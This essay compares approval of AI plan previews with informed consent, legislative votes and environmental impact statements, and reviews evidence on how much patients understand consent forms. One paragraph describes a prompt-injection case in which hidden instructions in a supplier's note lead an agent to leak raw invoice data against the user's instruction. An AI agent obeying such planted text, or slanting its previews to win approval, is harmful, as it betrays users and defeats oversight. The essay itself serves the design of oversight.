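# Informed consent, long bills and environmental impact statements as precedents for approving the previewed consequences of AI plans

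## What is a plan preview, and why compare it with consent forms, bills and impact statements?

A plan preview describes what an AI system plans to do and the consequences it predicts, before the system acts. The approver is the person or body that must agree before the system goes ahead. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email and files, already use simple versions of this arrangement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have each discussed it for systems far more capable than people. Medicine, legislatures and environmental law have much longer experience of asking people to approve consequences that someone else has described.

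Suppose a government asks an AI system to make the national power grid cheaper and more reliable. The system proposes closing eleven ageing power stations, running a new transmission line through a river valley and letting electricity prices change every half hour. It also forecasts that blackouts will become rarer and average bills will fall, but that bills in two northern regions will rise and the valley will lose some woodland. The energy minister must approve the plan before anything happens. She can read the forecast in an afternoon, but could not redo the calculations behind it in a year. The plan would affect millions of people who will never see the forecast.

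### Preview and approval

A preview of this kind describes what the system will do and predicts what will happen as a result, and either part can be wrong while the other is right. The system might carry out the plan exactly as shown, and bills might still rise everywhere. Or the forecast might be sound for the plan as written, but the system might do something else.

Approval means that someone who could have refused says yes after the preview and before the action. A system that announces its plan and proceeds after an hour without a reply has given notice, which is weaker than getting approval.

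Current agents mostly ask for approval of single steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval before irreversible actions such as sending emails, deleting files or making purchases. Under its decision rule, the agent stops and asks a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend without approval.

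A request to approve an agent's next step can leave out what the approver most needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction. Hossain and colleagues conclude that designers should organise approval around consequences instead of individual tool calls. A plan preview extends this idea to a whole plan and its predicted effects.

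### What an approval is for

An approval can catch errors, give permission or assign responsibility. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first role, preventing unintended harm, to aviation, and the second, authorising consequential actions, to the debate over autonomous weapons. Ordinary users of AI agents now have both roles.

An approver catches an error by noticing that a plan is harmful, mistaken or contrary to instructions, and refusing it. The obvious measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful proposals that an approver stops. Someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so when Hossain and colleagues tested approval screens, they also counted how many legitimate requests people let through. To catch an error, the approver must know or check something that the system got wrong. The minister may know that a clinic in the valley has no backup generator,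 but she is unlikely to find a mistake in the equations for power flow.

Permission, by contrast, can matter even when the plan contains no mistake. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes permissive consent as consent that releases people from duties. Even a surgeon with good judgement has a duty not to cut into other people, and a patient's consent lifts that duty for one operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an action under a certain description of it. By the same reasoning, approving the grid plan as shown does not permit a measure that the preview left out. Unlike the patient, the minister permits things that will happen to other people, and her authority to do so comes from her office, since the households have not agreed to anything individually.

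The traditions assign responsibility differently. Under *A-SAW* (2026), a workflow in which AI agents draft software architecture documents and people review them, a human signature transfers responsibility. Research ethics puts more of the burden on the person asking for consent. Under *The Nuremberg Code*, the 1947 response to Nazi medical experiments, everyone who initiates, directs or takes part in an experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of the subject's consent, and may not delegate that duty with impunity.

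Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give a test for when it is fair to blame the person who signed. They list nine roles that a person inside an automated decision process may play. Their corrective and accountability roles closely match error-catching and responsibility. Their justificatory role, in which a person supplies reasons that make a decision more legitimate, is more loosely related to permission. They argue that holding the person responsible can be legitimate if he or she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Otherwise the person may be what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", or what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame and so protects the technology and the people who built it. In one of their cases, the US Navy charged the captain of the destroyer *John S.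 McCain* with homicide after a collision in which neither helmsman realised which touchscreen station was steering the ship. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of similar scapegoating, because many failures of these arrangements are outside the human's control.

One signature can serve some of these purposes and not others. A minister who signs the grid plan without reading it has accepted responsibility for it and probably given legal permission, but she has not caught any problems in it.

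### Informed consent

Informed consent is voluntary permission from a competent person who knows and understands the relevant facts. It replaced an older medical ethos in which patients trusted doctors to decide for them. One Hippocratic text advised physicians to conceal most things from the patient. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) traces the modern doctrine to the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964.

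The Code already contains most of what later forms spell out. The subject must have legal capacity and free choice, and must know enough to make an "understanding and enlightened decision". Before accepting the subject's yes, the experimenter must disclose the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, its methods, the hazards reasonably to be expected and the possible effects on the subject's health. Nguyen and colleagues set out five elements of consent:

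- Voluntariness: the person decides without coercion or persuasion.
- Capacity: the person is able to make the decision, which rests on an ability to understand the information.
- Disclosure: the researchers provide all relevant information, including the purpose, risks, potential benefits and available alternatives.
- Understanding: the person comprehends the information and sees how it bears on his or her own situation.
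- Decision: the person agrees to take part, or does not.

Before enrolling someone in a clinical trial, researchers explain the study, hand over a written form and obtain a signature. Participants can still withdraw after signing. The Nuremberg Code let subjects end the experiment if they reached a physical or mental state in which continuing seemed impossible. US research rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) go further and let participants stop at any time, for any reason, without penalty or loss of benefits.

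Informed consent gives one non-expert a veto over any number of experts. Plato thought that a sick man should submit to the physician, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies. One is that the veto protects patients, who usually know their own good better than a doctor does and care about it more. Medical training hardly prepares anyone to know a patient's non-medical interests. But patients are sometimes plainly wrong about what will help them, and may in future refuse treatments that a reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. Another reply appeals to autonomy, a person's authority over their own life, which does not depend on being right. If people have a veto over previewed AI plans only because they judge better than the system, the veto loses its basis as the system's judgement overtakes theirs. A veto based on autonomy survives, though a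 minister deciding for a whole country can appeal to autonomy less directly than a patient can.

A patient's consent counts only if it is informed, but doctors must generally respect a competent adult's refusal even when it rests on a clear misunderstanding.

Doctors have their own reasons to collect signatures. *Money matters*, a 2024 article on consent to medical costs, distinguishes two functions of consent, giving permission and conveying information about risk, and notes that meeting the legal standards for both reduces liability. A consent form can therefore succeed as a legal record even if the patient understood little of it.

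### Legislation

On 19 November 2026 the US Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). The bill had 417 pages when leading senators unveiled it in October (News From The States, 2026, *Bipartisan permitting bill in Congress could speed energy projects*). Like the minister, a senator voting on such a bill must give a single yes or no to a large plan whose effects fall mainly on others.

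*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the usual route to that vote. A member introduces a bill, typically after consulting the chamber's nonpartisan drafting lawyers, and the bill goes to a committee with expertise in the subject. The committee may, but need not, hold hearings, where agencies, industries and citizens' groups testify about the bill's strengths and weaknesses. At a meeting called a markup, committee members amend or replace the text, and a majority vote sends the bill to the full chamber.

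The House considers most bills that reach its floor under a procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and that requires approval by two-thirds of those voting. The Rules Committee, which often acts for the majority leadership, sets tailored terms for other bills. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so contested bills usually need 60 of the 100 votes to reach a final vote. Both chambers must then agree to identical text, either by trading amendments or through a joint conference committee. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Many bills skip or reorder some of these stages.

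A bill is an odder preview than a consent form because its text consists of rules. Legislators get predictions of what those rules will do from outside the bill, through hearings, briefings and colleagues. The text can also change substantially after a committee studies it and before members cast the final vote.

### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, makes US federal agencies describe environmental consequences before they act. *NEPA Without CEQ* explains that the act's core requirement is a "detailed statement", called an environmental impact statement (EIS), for major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. Agencies have written them for forest plans and shipping channels, and a transmission line like the minister's could well need one if it crossed federal land.

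For most of the Act's history, agencies followed regulations issued in 1978 by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office overseeing NEPA. The agency publishes a draft describing its proposal, the alternatives and the predicted effects of each. The public, state and local governments, Indian tribes and other agencies comment on the draft. The agency answers the comments in a final statement, then signs a record of decision explaining what it chose and why. The statute does not require it to choose the least damaging option. In *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), the Council called the statement a tool for better decisions and warned agencies against treating it as an end in itself.

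This procedure has recently become less extensive. The Council finished removing its government-wide regulations with a final rule in the Federal Register (2026). According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, new agency procedures generally make publishing a draft optional and may limit public comment. The program also reports that the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that courts must defer substantially to agencies on what a statement covers. Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations* adds that some agencies now take only the public input that the statute requires. Research on statements from before 2025 therefore describes the fuller process.

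### The precedents side by side

In all three precedents, the people who describe the plan tend to want it approved, though the precedents differ in almost everything else. Researchers need participants, agencies write impact statements for projects they have proposed, and committees rarely mark up a bill unless they expect a majority for it. An AI system that writes the preview of its own plan is in a similar position, at least if its training rewards it for getting plans approved.

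| | Informed consent | Bill in the US Congress | Impact statement under NEPA | AI plan preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the description | The doctors or researchers proposing the intervention | Members, staff and drafting lawyers, then the committee | The agency proposing the action | Usually the AI system that made the plan |
| Who approves | The patient or trial participant | Both chambers, then normally the president | The same agency | The user, or an official such as the minister |
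| Who bears the consequences | Mainly the approver | The public | Nearby communities, the environment and the wider public | The user in small tasks, many other people in large ones |
| Are alternatives shown? | Yes | Through amendments, if the rules allow them; the final vote is yes or no | Yes, including taking no action | Depends on the design; simple prompts show one action |
| Can approval be withdrawn? | Yes, in research at any time | Only by passing another law | The agency can revisit its decision, but finished works remain | Only for steps that someone can still stop or undo |

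These differences determine which question about previews each precedent can answer. Consent is the best precedent for studying comprehension, meaning what an approver can correctly state or apply about the thing approved, measured by a test rather than by self-report. This is because one person approves one description, and a researcher can question that person soon after they sign. The questioning can show that a trial participant who signed the form cannot name a single risk, which the signature alone would not reveal.

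Researchers can use Congress to study how reading and delegation affect approval. Members approve far more text than one person can study, much of it outside their expertise, and they can rely on staff, committees and party leaders. The House records how each member votes electronically, so researchers can compare those votes with the time available for reading and with the positions of colleagues the member trusts.

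Environmental impact statements record forecasts before construction begins. Years later, investigators can compare the predicted effects of a reservoir or road with the actual ones. They can also use the records to examine whether the statement influenced the decision, by comparing the option the agency favoured at the start with the one it chose.

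## How much do patients understand of what they agree to?

About three-quarters of clinical trial participants know that they can leave the trial, but only about half understand that their treatment is assigned at random. Patients in ordinary care seem to do no better, and many people who misunderstand what they signed are confident that they understood it.

### Pooled results from clinical trials

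The estimates for trials come from a 2015 meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, which statistically pooled 103 earlier studies covering 135 groups of participants, a third of them in cancer trials. In 34 of the groups, parents or guardians had consented for a child. The meta-analysis excluded patients with cognitive deficits and studies that tried to improve participants' understanding, so its results describe routine consent among people capable of giving it.

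| Element of consent | Share who understood it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8% |
| Voluntary participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
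| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Alternative treatment after withdrawal | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4% |
| That the trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Participants best understood the points that resemble other agreements, such as being free to refuse or leave. They least understood the methods specific to research, such as randomization and placebos. Randomization uses chance to decide which treatment each participant receives. A placebo is an inactive treatment that looks like the real one, which lets researchers separate a drug's effect from the effect of simply being treated. More participants knew that a trial had risks than could name one.

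The confidence intervals are wide because results varied between studies. Nguyen and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true level of understanding differs from trial to trial and estimates the average. The interval for understanding of placebo spans 29 percentage points, partly because only 15 datasets covered placebo.

Such an average is a poor guide to any particular trial. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested participants with a questionnaire and published it. The share who understood randomization ranged from 10% in an Argentine study of rheumatology patients to 96% in one group of an American HIV vaccine study. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomization, placebo and risks. That overstates their evidence, since in most of the studies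 they list for randomization, at least half of the participants answered correctly.

Some of this variation is associated with education and health. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with less schooling were less likely to understand randomization, placebo or their freedom to withdraw. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the nature of the study or to name a risk. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to know that they could refuse or leave, perhaps because they feared their doctor's disapproval. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali reviewed by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants.

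Understanding did not improve over the 30 years that the meta-analysis covers. Nguyen and colleagues looked separately at the most recent 20 and 13 years and again found no significant change in any element. They suggest four possible reasons: understanding had reached its ceiling, trials had become harder to explain, investigators had not tried hard enough, or the data were too sparse to show an improvement. Better consent forms and longer discussions have raised scores in trials, which is evidence against a ceiling.

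### The retracted update

In *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported an update with 117 studies and 22,118 participants. Their estimates were far more extreme than the earlier ones. They found that 97.5% of participants understood confidentiality and 39.4% understood randomization, but only 4.8% understood placebo, about a tenth of the earlier figure.

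PLOS One retracted the article on 3 June 2025. The editors explained in the *Retraction* (2025) that it belonged to a series of submissions in which they suspected manipulation of the publication process, and that this put the "validity and provenance" of the results in question. The authors either did not respond directly or could not be reached.

The placebo figure of 4.8% conflicts with other numbers in the same article, although the editors did not point to an error in the calculations. When Wu and colleagues split their results by national development, understanding of placebo was 24.9% in the least developed countries, 43.4% in developing countries and 64% in developed countries. An average of three groups cannot be lower than the lowest of them, so it cannot be 4.8%. The confidentiality figure of 97.5% is higher than the result for any of the three groups. The number of studies also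 changes, from 117 in the abstract to 114 in the results.

Wu and colleagues say they used a random-effects model, yet their confidence interval for placebo runs only from 4.4% to 5.2%. That model could not produce such a narrow interval from studies whose results vary this much. A likely explanation for the error is that the calculation weighted each study by its apparent precision and ignored the variation between studies.

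That method gives much more weight to results near 0% or 100%. The sampling variance of a proportion *p* in a study of *n* people is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero at both extremes. Suppose one study of 100 people finds that 50% understood placebo, and another of 100 finds that 2% did. The simple average is 26%. Weighting each result by the inverse of its variance gives the 2% study about 13 times the weight of the other, and the pooled figure falls to 5.5%. The same arithmetic would push a high figure, such as the one for confidentiality, towards 100%.

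Question format affects scores, but it explains the gap poorly, because many of the studies in the update were already in the 2015 analysis, with the same questions and answers. The 2015 figures are therefore the ones to use, as rough averages. They support the claim that about half of trial participants understand randomization and placebo, but their decimal places are unreliable.

### How researchers measure comprehension

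In a closed questionnaire, participants choose among given answers. It is quick to score, but someone who understood nothing would still get about half of the true-or-false questions right by guessing. With open questions, participants answer in their own words. Nguyen and colleagues found lower scores on open questions than on closed ones for the purpose of the study, voluntariness, freedom to withdraw and naming a risk. They think the open format may come closer to people's real understanding.

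Another method is to ask participants to retell the whole study. Burgess, Gerber and colleagues did this in *An evaluation of informed consent comprehension by adult trial participants* (2019) with 46 people who had just joined heart-disease trials at a South African hospital. Participants first rated their own understanding of 11 concepts as either good enough or little to nothing. They then described the trial as they would to a friend, with standard prompts if they left something out. Two reviewers judged the recordings.

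The two methods gave similar results for participants' basic rights. Almost everyone said they understood that taking part was voluntary and that they could leave, and almost everyone could explain it. But while 80% said they understood the risks, 17% could show it. The figures were 50% and 13% for randomization, and 37% and 20% for placebo. Seven people claimed to understand all 11 concepts, but only one showed this in the retelling. The doctors who took participants' consent each had at least eight years of experience with clinical trials.

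Questionnaires show the same overconfidence as retellings, which can underrate people who understand an idea but explain it badly. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but 14.3% scored high on the test. *Enhancing informed consent through multimedia tools in pediatric spinal surgery* (2024), a review of consent before spinal operations on children, lists reasons why people report more understanding than they have: they may overestimate it, want to seem competent or be reluctant to admit confusion. In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include, 10% of participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions.

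People's confidence that they understand a consent text only weakly predicts how well they understand it. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, showed 275 Romanian adults a consent text for a minor diagnostic procedure and asked eight multiple-choice questions about it. The average score was 6.81. The correlation between people's scores and their ratings of their own understanding was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. The scores were probably high partly because most participants had degrees, the text was short and nobody was facing a real procedure.

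The timing of the tests complicates all these results. A patient who understood a risk when signing but forgot it a month later still gave informed consent, yet would seem uninformed if tested later. Some studies in the 2015 meta-analysis tested people years after they had joined a trial. Nguyen and colleagues found that later testing was associated with lower scores for confidentiality and for naming a risk, but not for randomization or placebo. Forgetting may therefore explain some of people's trouble naming risks, but it less convincingly explains their trouble understanding how trials work.

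Most tests also rely on memory, although people who sign a consent form can reread it. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska found one study, of Italian patients with multiple sclerosis, that let people search the consent text while they answered. Everyone correctly identified their right to withdraw, but the share of correct answers about the study's benefits ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether people found the relevant passage.

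### Surgery, anaesthesia and other ordinary treatment

Researchers have studied patients' understanding much more in trials than in routine care. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients in routine care probably understand less, since doctors usually take more trouble to explain a trial. The limited evidence suggests that understanding is similar in the two settings. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* (2022) compared trial participants and routine patients at one cancer centre. Most people in both groups said they understood well, yet 20% of each group could not name their cancer diagnosis correctly.

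Bär, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of informed consent in routine clinical practice*, tested patients at Leipzig University Hospital immediately after they had discussed their coming anaesthesia with a doctor. The patients wrote down their planned type of anaesthesia, at least one risk the doctor had mentioned and any alternatives discussed. Of the 366 patients whose answers the researchers could compare, 197 (54%) got at least one of these wrong.

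The anaesthetists could not tell who had understood. They believed that 94.4% of the patients who made a mistake had understood the procedure, and 95.3% of those who made none. This is discouraging for any arrangement in which the person giving the explanation also judges whether it worked. Longer consultations did not help. The median was 16 minutes in one group and 17 in the other. Patients with gaps in their understanding tended to be older and less educated.

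In surgery, patients often cannot understand the risks because nobody has described them. Patil, Chawathey and Malim (2023), in *Adequacy of Informed Consent in Elective Surgical Procedures*, surveyed 221 patients at a hospital in Navi Mumbai, India, in 2016 and 2017. About 94% said they had understood the information, and 96% were satisfied with it. But only 41% said that anyone had told them about possible complications, and about the same share had heard about alternatives. The researchers found a description of the risks in only two of the consent forms. The patients may have understood what they were told, but they had little way of knowing what had been left out.

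Smaller studies elsewhere describe the same problem:

- In Lahore, Pakistan, *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients* (2023) covered 50 people. The Lahore audit found that 64% claimed to have understood everything, while 8% had received any information about risks.
- In Mekelle, Ethiopia, 99% of 310 surgical patients or their relatives had signed a form, according to *Surgical informed consent practice and associated factors among adult postoperative patients* (2025). Just over half had heard about possible complications, and 15% about whether alternatives existed.
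- In Debre Markos, also in Ethiopia, nine of 298 women who had obstetric or gynaecological surgery had read the form. *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent* (2025) reports that 94% knew why they were having the operation, but 70.5% did not know the risks of anaesthesia.

These surveys rely on patients' memories of what doctors told them, so some patients may have heard about risks and forgotten. But forgetting cannot explain the forms in Navi Mumbai. Nearly all patients can sign consent forms even when almost no risks are disclosed.

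### Therapeutic misconception

Someone can remember every fact on a consent form and still misunderstand what a trial is for. In one such misunderstanding, called therapeutic misconception, a participant believes the trial is designed around his or her own treatment. Appelbaum and colleagues introduced the term in 1982 after interviewing psychiatric patients who did not appreciate the difference between research and treatment (recounted in Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, 2007).

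One cancer patient interviewed for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023) knew that a computer would choose the treatment at random. But the patient also thought that staff would enter details of the illness, that the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate, and that a high symptom score would count towards a particular group. This patient might well have answered a questionnaire item about randomization correctly. A member of staff in the same study recalled patients who agreed to join and then asked, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?"

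The mistake matters because a doctor in ordinary practice chooses a treatment to benefit the patient, while a randomized trial assigns treatment by chance to learn something that may benefit others. A patient who expects the treatment to be chosen for them personally may join a trial and lose time on a treatment that a doctor would not have picked.

Patients can also understand the purpose of a trial but get the odds wrong, which the bioethicists Horng and Grady call therapeutic misestimation. They consider misconception always ethically troubling, but think the seriousness of misestimation depends on its size and on the person. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. Such damage might end her career, so the error matters more for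 her than it would for a patient whose work doesn't depend on her fingertips.

Estimates of how common therapeutic misconception is depend on which of these mistakes researchers count. Nguyen and colleagues found that 62.4% of participants did not have it, but they defined it as being unaware that the treatment might not succeed, which is closer to misestimation. Henderson and colleagues complained in 2007 that the field had no consistent definition, and *Clinical features of Parkinson’s disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* reports that researchers still disagree on how to measure it and some dispute how common it is. The interviews show that some participants make the mistake, but not that two in five do.

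It is also unclear how often the mistake changes people's decisions. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* reports an experiment with hypothetical trials in which people who read an explanation of the scientific reasons for a trial's design had less misconception but were about as willing to join. Tănase and colleagues likewise found no relation between comprehension scores and willingness to sign. Both results suggest that some people would agree even if they understood more, though neither comes from patients making a real choice.

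### Does poor understanding make consent invalid?

If valid consent requires understanding randomization, about half of the participants in randomized trials may not have given it. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this conclusion or change the requirement.

Faden and Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two meanings of informed consent. The more demanding one, which the book defends, is autonomous authorization, in which the patient intentionally authorizes the procedure with substantial understanding and without being controlled by someone else. The other is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A patient who signs a valid form without understanding it has consented only in the second sense.

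This account explains why a signature alone seems inadequate. It also allows for imperfect knowledge, since Faden and Beauchamp treat autonomy as a matter of degree and require substantial rather than complete understanding. *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* describes a stricter view, held by some writers, that ignorance of relevant facts compromises a person's autonomy even if she chose not to know them. On that view, a patient who tells her surgeon to spare her the details has made a less autonomous decision, although many people would say that she has used her authority sensibly.

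The main objection to autonomous authorization is that few of its supporters accept what follows from it. *From the Director*, an article from the American research ethics organisation PRIM&R, sets out the argument of the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer. They point out that therapeutic misconception is so common that the account implies much current research is unethical. They add that a strict requirement can itself be disrespectful. Suppose a trial compares two standard treatments for depression with similar expected risks and benefits, and the investigators explain it clearly. Turning away a willing adult because she has not grasped randomization would override her decision and protect her from very little.

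A supporter of autonomous authorization could reply that consent is not valid just because the practice is widespread, and that researchers should explain trials better. That reply is strongest for risky trials, but it is hard to believe that the depression trial wrongs everyone who has misunderstood how the researchers assign treatments.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill proposed a narrower account in their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*. People have standing protections against others cutting them, drugging them or disclosing their secrets. On their account, a patient who consents waives particular protections for a particular purpose and keeps the rest. She therefore needs to know which protections she is giving up, but not everything that might be relevant, and the doctor must communicate honestly and in terms she can follow. Someone consenting to an appendectomy must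 know that the surgeon will open her abdomen and remove her appendix, but need not know how the anaesthetic works. Likewise, a minister approving the grid plan would have to know that she was permitting the loss of woodland in the valley, but not how the system had modelled power flow.

This reduces how much a patient must understand, but the poor understanding found in trials still matters. A participant in a randomized trial gives up one protection, the ordinary expectation that the doctor will choose the treatment for the patient's own good. The cancer patient who believed that the computer would pick the more appropriate treatment did not know that this protection was gone. If consent waives only what a person knowingly waives, randomization is one of the few things participants must understand, and it is also what they understand least. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*,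 the philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich reach the compatible conclusion that even when a competent person agrees voluntarily, the consent is valid only if it meets a requirement of understanding.

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, rejects the requirement that participants understand what investigators must disclose. He thinks this standard view mistakes an ethical aspiration for a minimum standard, makes investigators wholly responsible for comprehension, and would force them to stop many otherwise ethical studies.

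Sreenivasan argues from one plausible purpose of comprehension, which is to let people protect their own interests. Some trials have already passed an ethics committee, are beyond the earliest phase of testing and offer participants direct benefits that outweigh the risks. Joining such a trial is in a participant's medical interests whether or not she understands the balance of risks and benefits. He concludes that her consent is valid if investigators have given her the relevant information and she agrees voluntarily.

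Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a trial of two accepted treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies that serve only the research, which makes it riskier than ordinary care without benefiting the patient more. A few studies avoid these extras, for example by comparing the results of existing practice. But their participants are right to believe that their care is directed at their own well-being, so they do not have the therapeutic misconception that Sreenivasan set out to excuse. He also cannot extend his argument to all low-risk trials, because it depends on the participant's interests already being protected.

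Bromwich nevertheless accepts part of his view. Researchers may have to disclose more than participants have to understand, because they know things about a trial that participants cannot find out for themselves. A researcher who withholds this information can control the participant's decision, which makes the consent less voluntary. Millum and Bromwich later built on this point to argue that disclosure and understanding have distinct functions. On this approach, hiding a risk can invalidate consent even if the participant's failure to understand the same risk, once disclosed, would not. The surgical forms in Navi Mumbai would then be a more serious failure than the wrong answers in Leipzig.

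This position is the most convincing, though it leaves open how much a person must understand. Bromwich notes that people can validly sell a laptop without knowing what the buyer will do with it, and can validly join a trial of a new tuberculosis drug before anyone knows all its risks. So valid consent cannot require knowledge of every consequence. The evidence from trials suggests that most people understand their right to refuse, and that the largest gaps are in their understanding of what they are agreeing to.

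Sreenivasan also asks why uninformed consent should count for less than uninformed refusal, which doctors accept. Bromwich answers that consent permits something that would otherwise violate a person's rights, while refusal leaves those rights unchanged. A patient who refuses an operation out of ignorance may lose a benefit, but nobody wrongs her by leaving her alone. This answer is less complete when someone decides on behalf of others. If the minister rejects the grid plan because she has misread it, households that did not make that choice will keep having blackouts.

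## Can better consent procedures raise understanding?

Better consent procedures usually raise scores on a comprehension test by about 3 to 12 points out of 100. Asking patients questions and correcting their answers seems to work better than rewriting the form. Patients who understand more mostly make the same choices as other patients, with exceptions such as the treatment of early prostate cancer.

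Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomized trials of 54 attempts to improve consent to research. Because the trials used different tests, the reviewers pooled the results as standardized mean differences. A standardized mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. If the standard deviation is 15 points, a standardized difference of 0.5 means a gap of 7.5 points.

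For consent to surgery and other treatment, 52 controlled trials published between 2008 and 2018 tested 60 interventions. The trials varied too much for their results to be pooled, so the table shows how many interventions produced a statistically significant gain, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The median gains come from the scores that Nishimura and colleagues list for individual trials.

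| Method | Research: significant gains | Research: median gain, in percentage points | Treatment: significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or extra written material | 9 of 22 | 3 | 6 of 14 |
| Video and other multimedia | 5 of 16 | 4 | 15 of 27 |
| Interactive digital programs | Counted under multimedia | Counted under multimedia | 11 of 13 |
| Longer discussion | 3 of 6 | 10.5 | No separate count |
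| Quizzes with feedback, or teach-back | 1 of 3 | 11 | 3 of 3 |

Counting significant results can mislead when trials are small. Two of the three quiz interventions in research raised scores by 10 and 11 points, but their trials had only 32 and 24 participants, too few to rule out chance.

### Shorter and rewritten forms

A rewritten form usually has shorter sentences, everyday words and a clearer layout. Nishimura and colleagues calculated a pooled effect of 1.73 standard deviations for such forms. If that were right, the average reader of a rewritten form would outscore about 96% of people who read the standard one.

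The individual trials do not support such a large effect. Most found no significant improvement, and the median gain was three points. The pooled figure leaves out trials that did not publish enough data, most of which found no significant benefit. It also depends heavily on simulations, in which people imagine joining a study. The effect was 2.23 in simulated settings and 0.57 in real ones, where the confidence interval included zero.

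*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of what rewriting can do. The researchers gave 334 American adults one of three forms describing the same stroke-prevention study. The long form was the one the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in the actual study. The researchers made the medium form by cutting repetition, simplifying the language and putting the risks into tables. They based the short form on a summary template from the US Food and Drug Administration.

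| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form did best, and the short form did about as well as a form five times its length. Readers of the short form more often wanted to know more about the study's procedures, so it may have left out too much. Almost everyone felt well informed whichever form they read.

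These participants probably read more carefully than patients do. A timer on each page encouraged them to read it, and nobody was deciding about their own treatment. Emanuel and colleagues warn that when researchers attach a short summary to a standard form, participants routinely ignore the full version. A one-page summary attached to a long plan preview might likewise lead people to ignore the full preview.

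Very simple language may help more than moderately simple language. In an American trial of 100 cataract patients, those who only heard the usual explanation scored 7.7 out of 12. Patients who received a sheet written at a second-grade level, roughly that of a seven-year-old, scored 10.8. Those who received a sheet at an eighth-grade level scored 9.1, which was not a significant improvement over the usual explanation.

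Hospitals can also replace a blank form, on which the doctor writes the risks by hand, with a procedure-specific form that already lists the risks of one operation. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* (Norvill, Bent and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies and found that such forms were more legible and recorded risks more completely. The randomized studies had mixed results on whether patients understood or remembered more. In a trial with heart-bypass patients, 82% of those with the specific form understood the risks, compared with 10% of those with the ordinary form. In a trial with hip-replacement patients, the two groups remembered 16% and 13% of the risks four weeks after surgery, and 30% of patients could not remember any.

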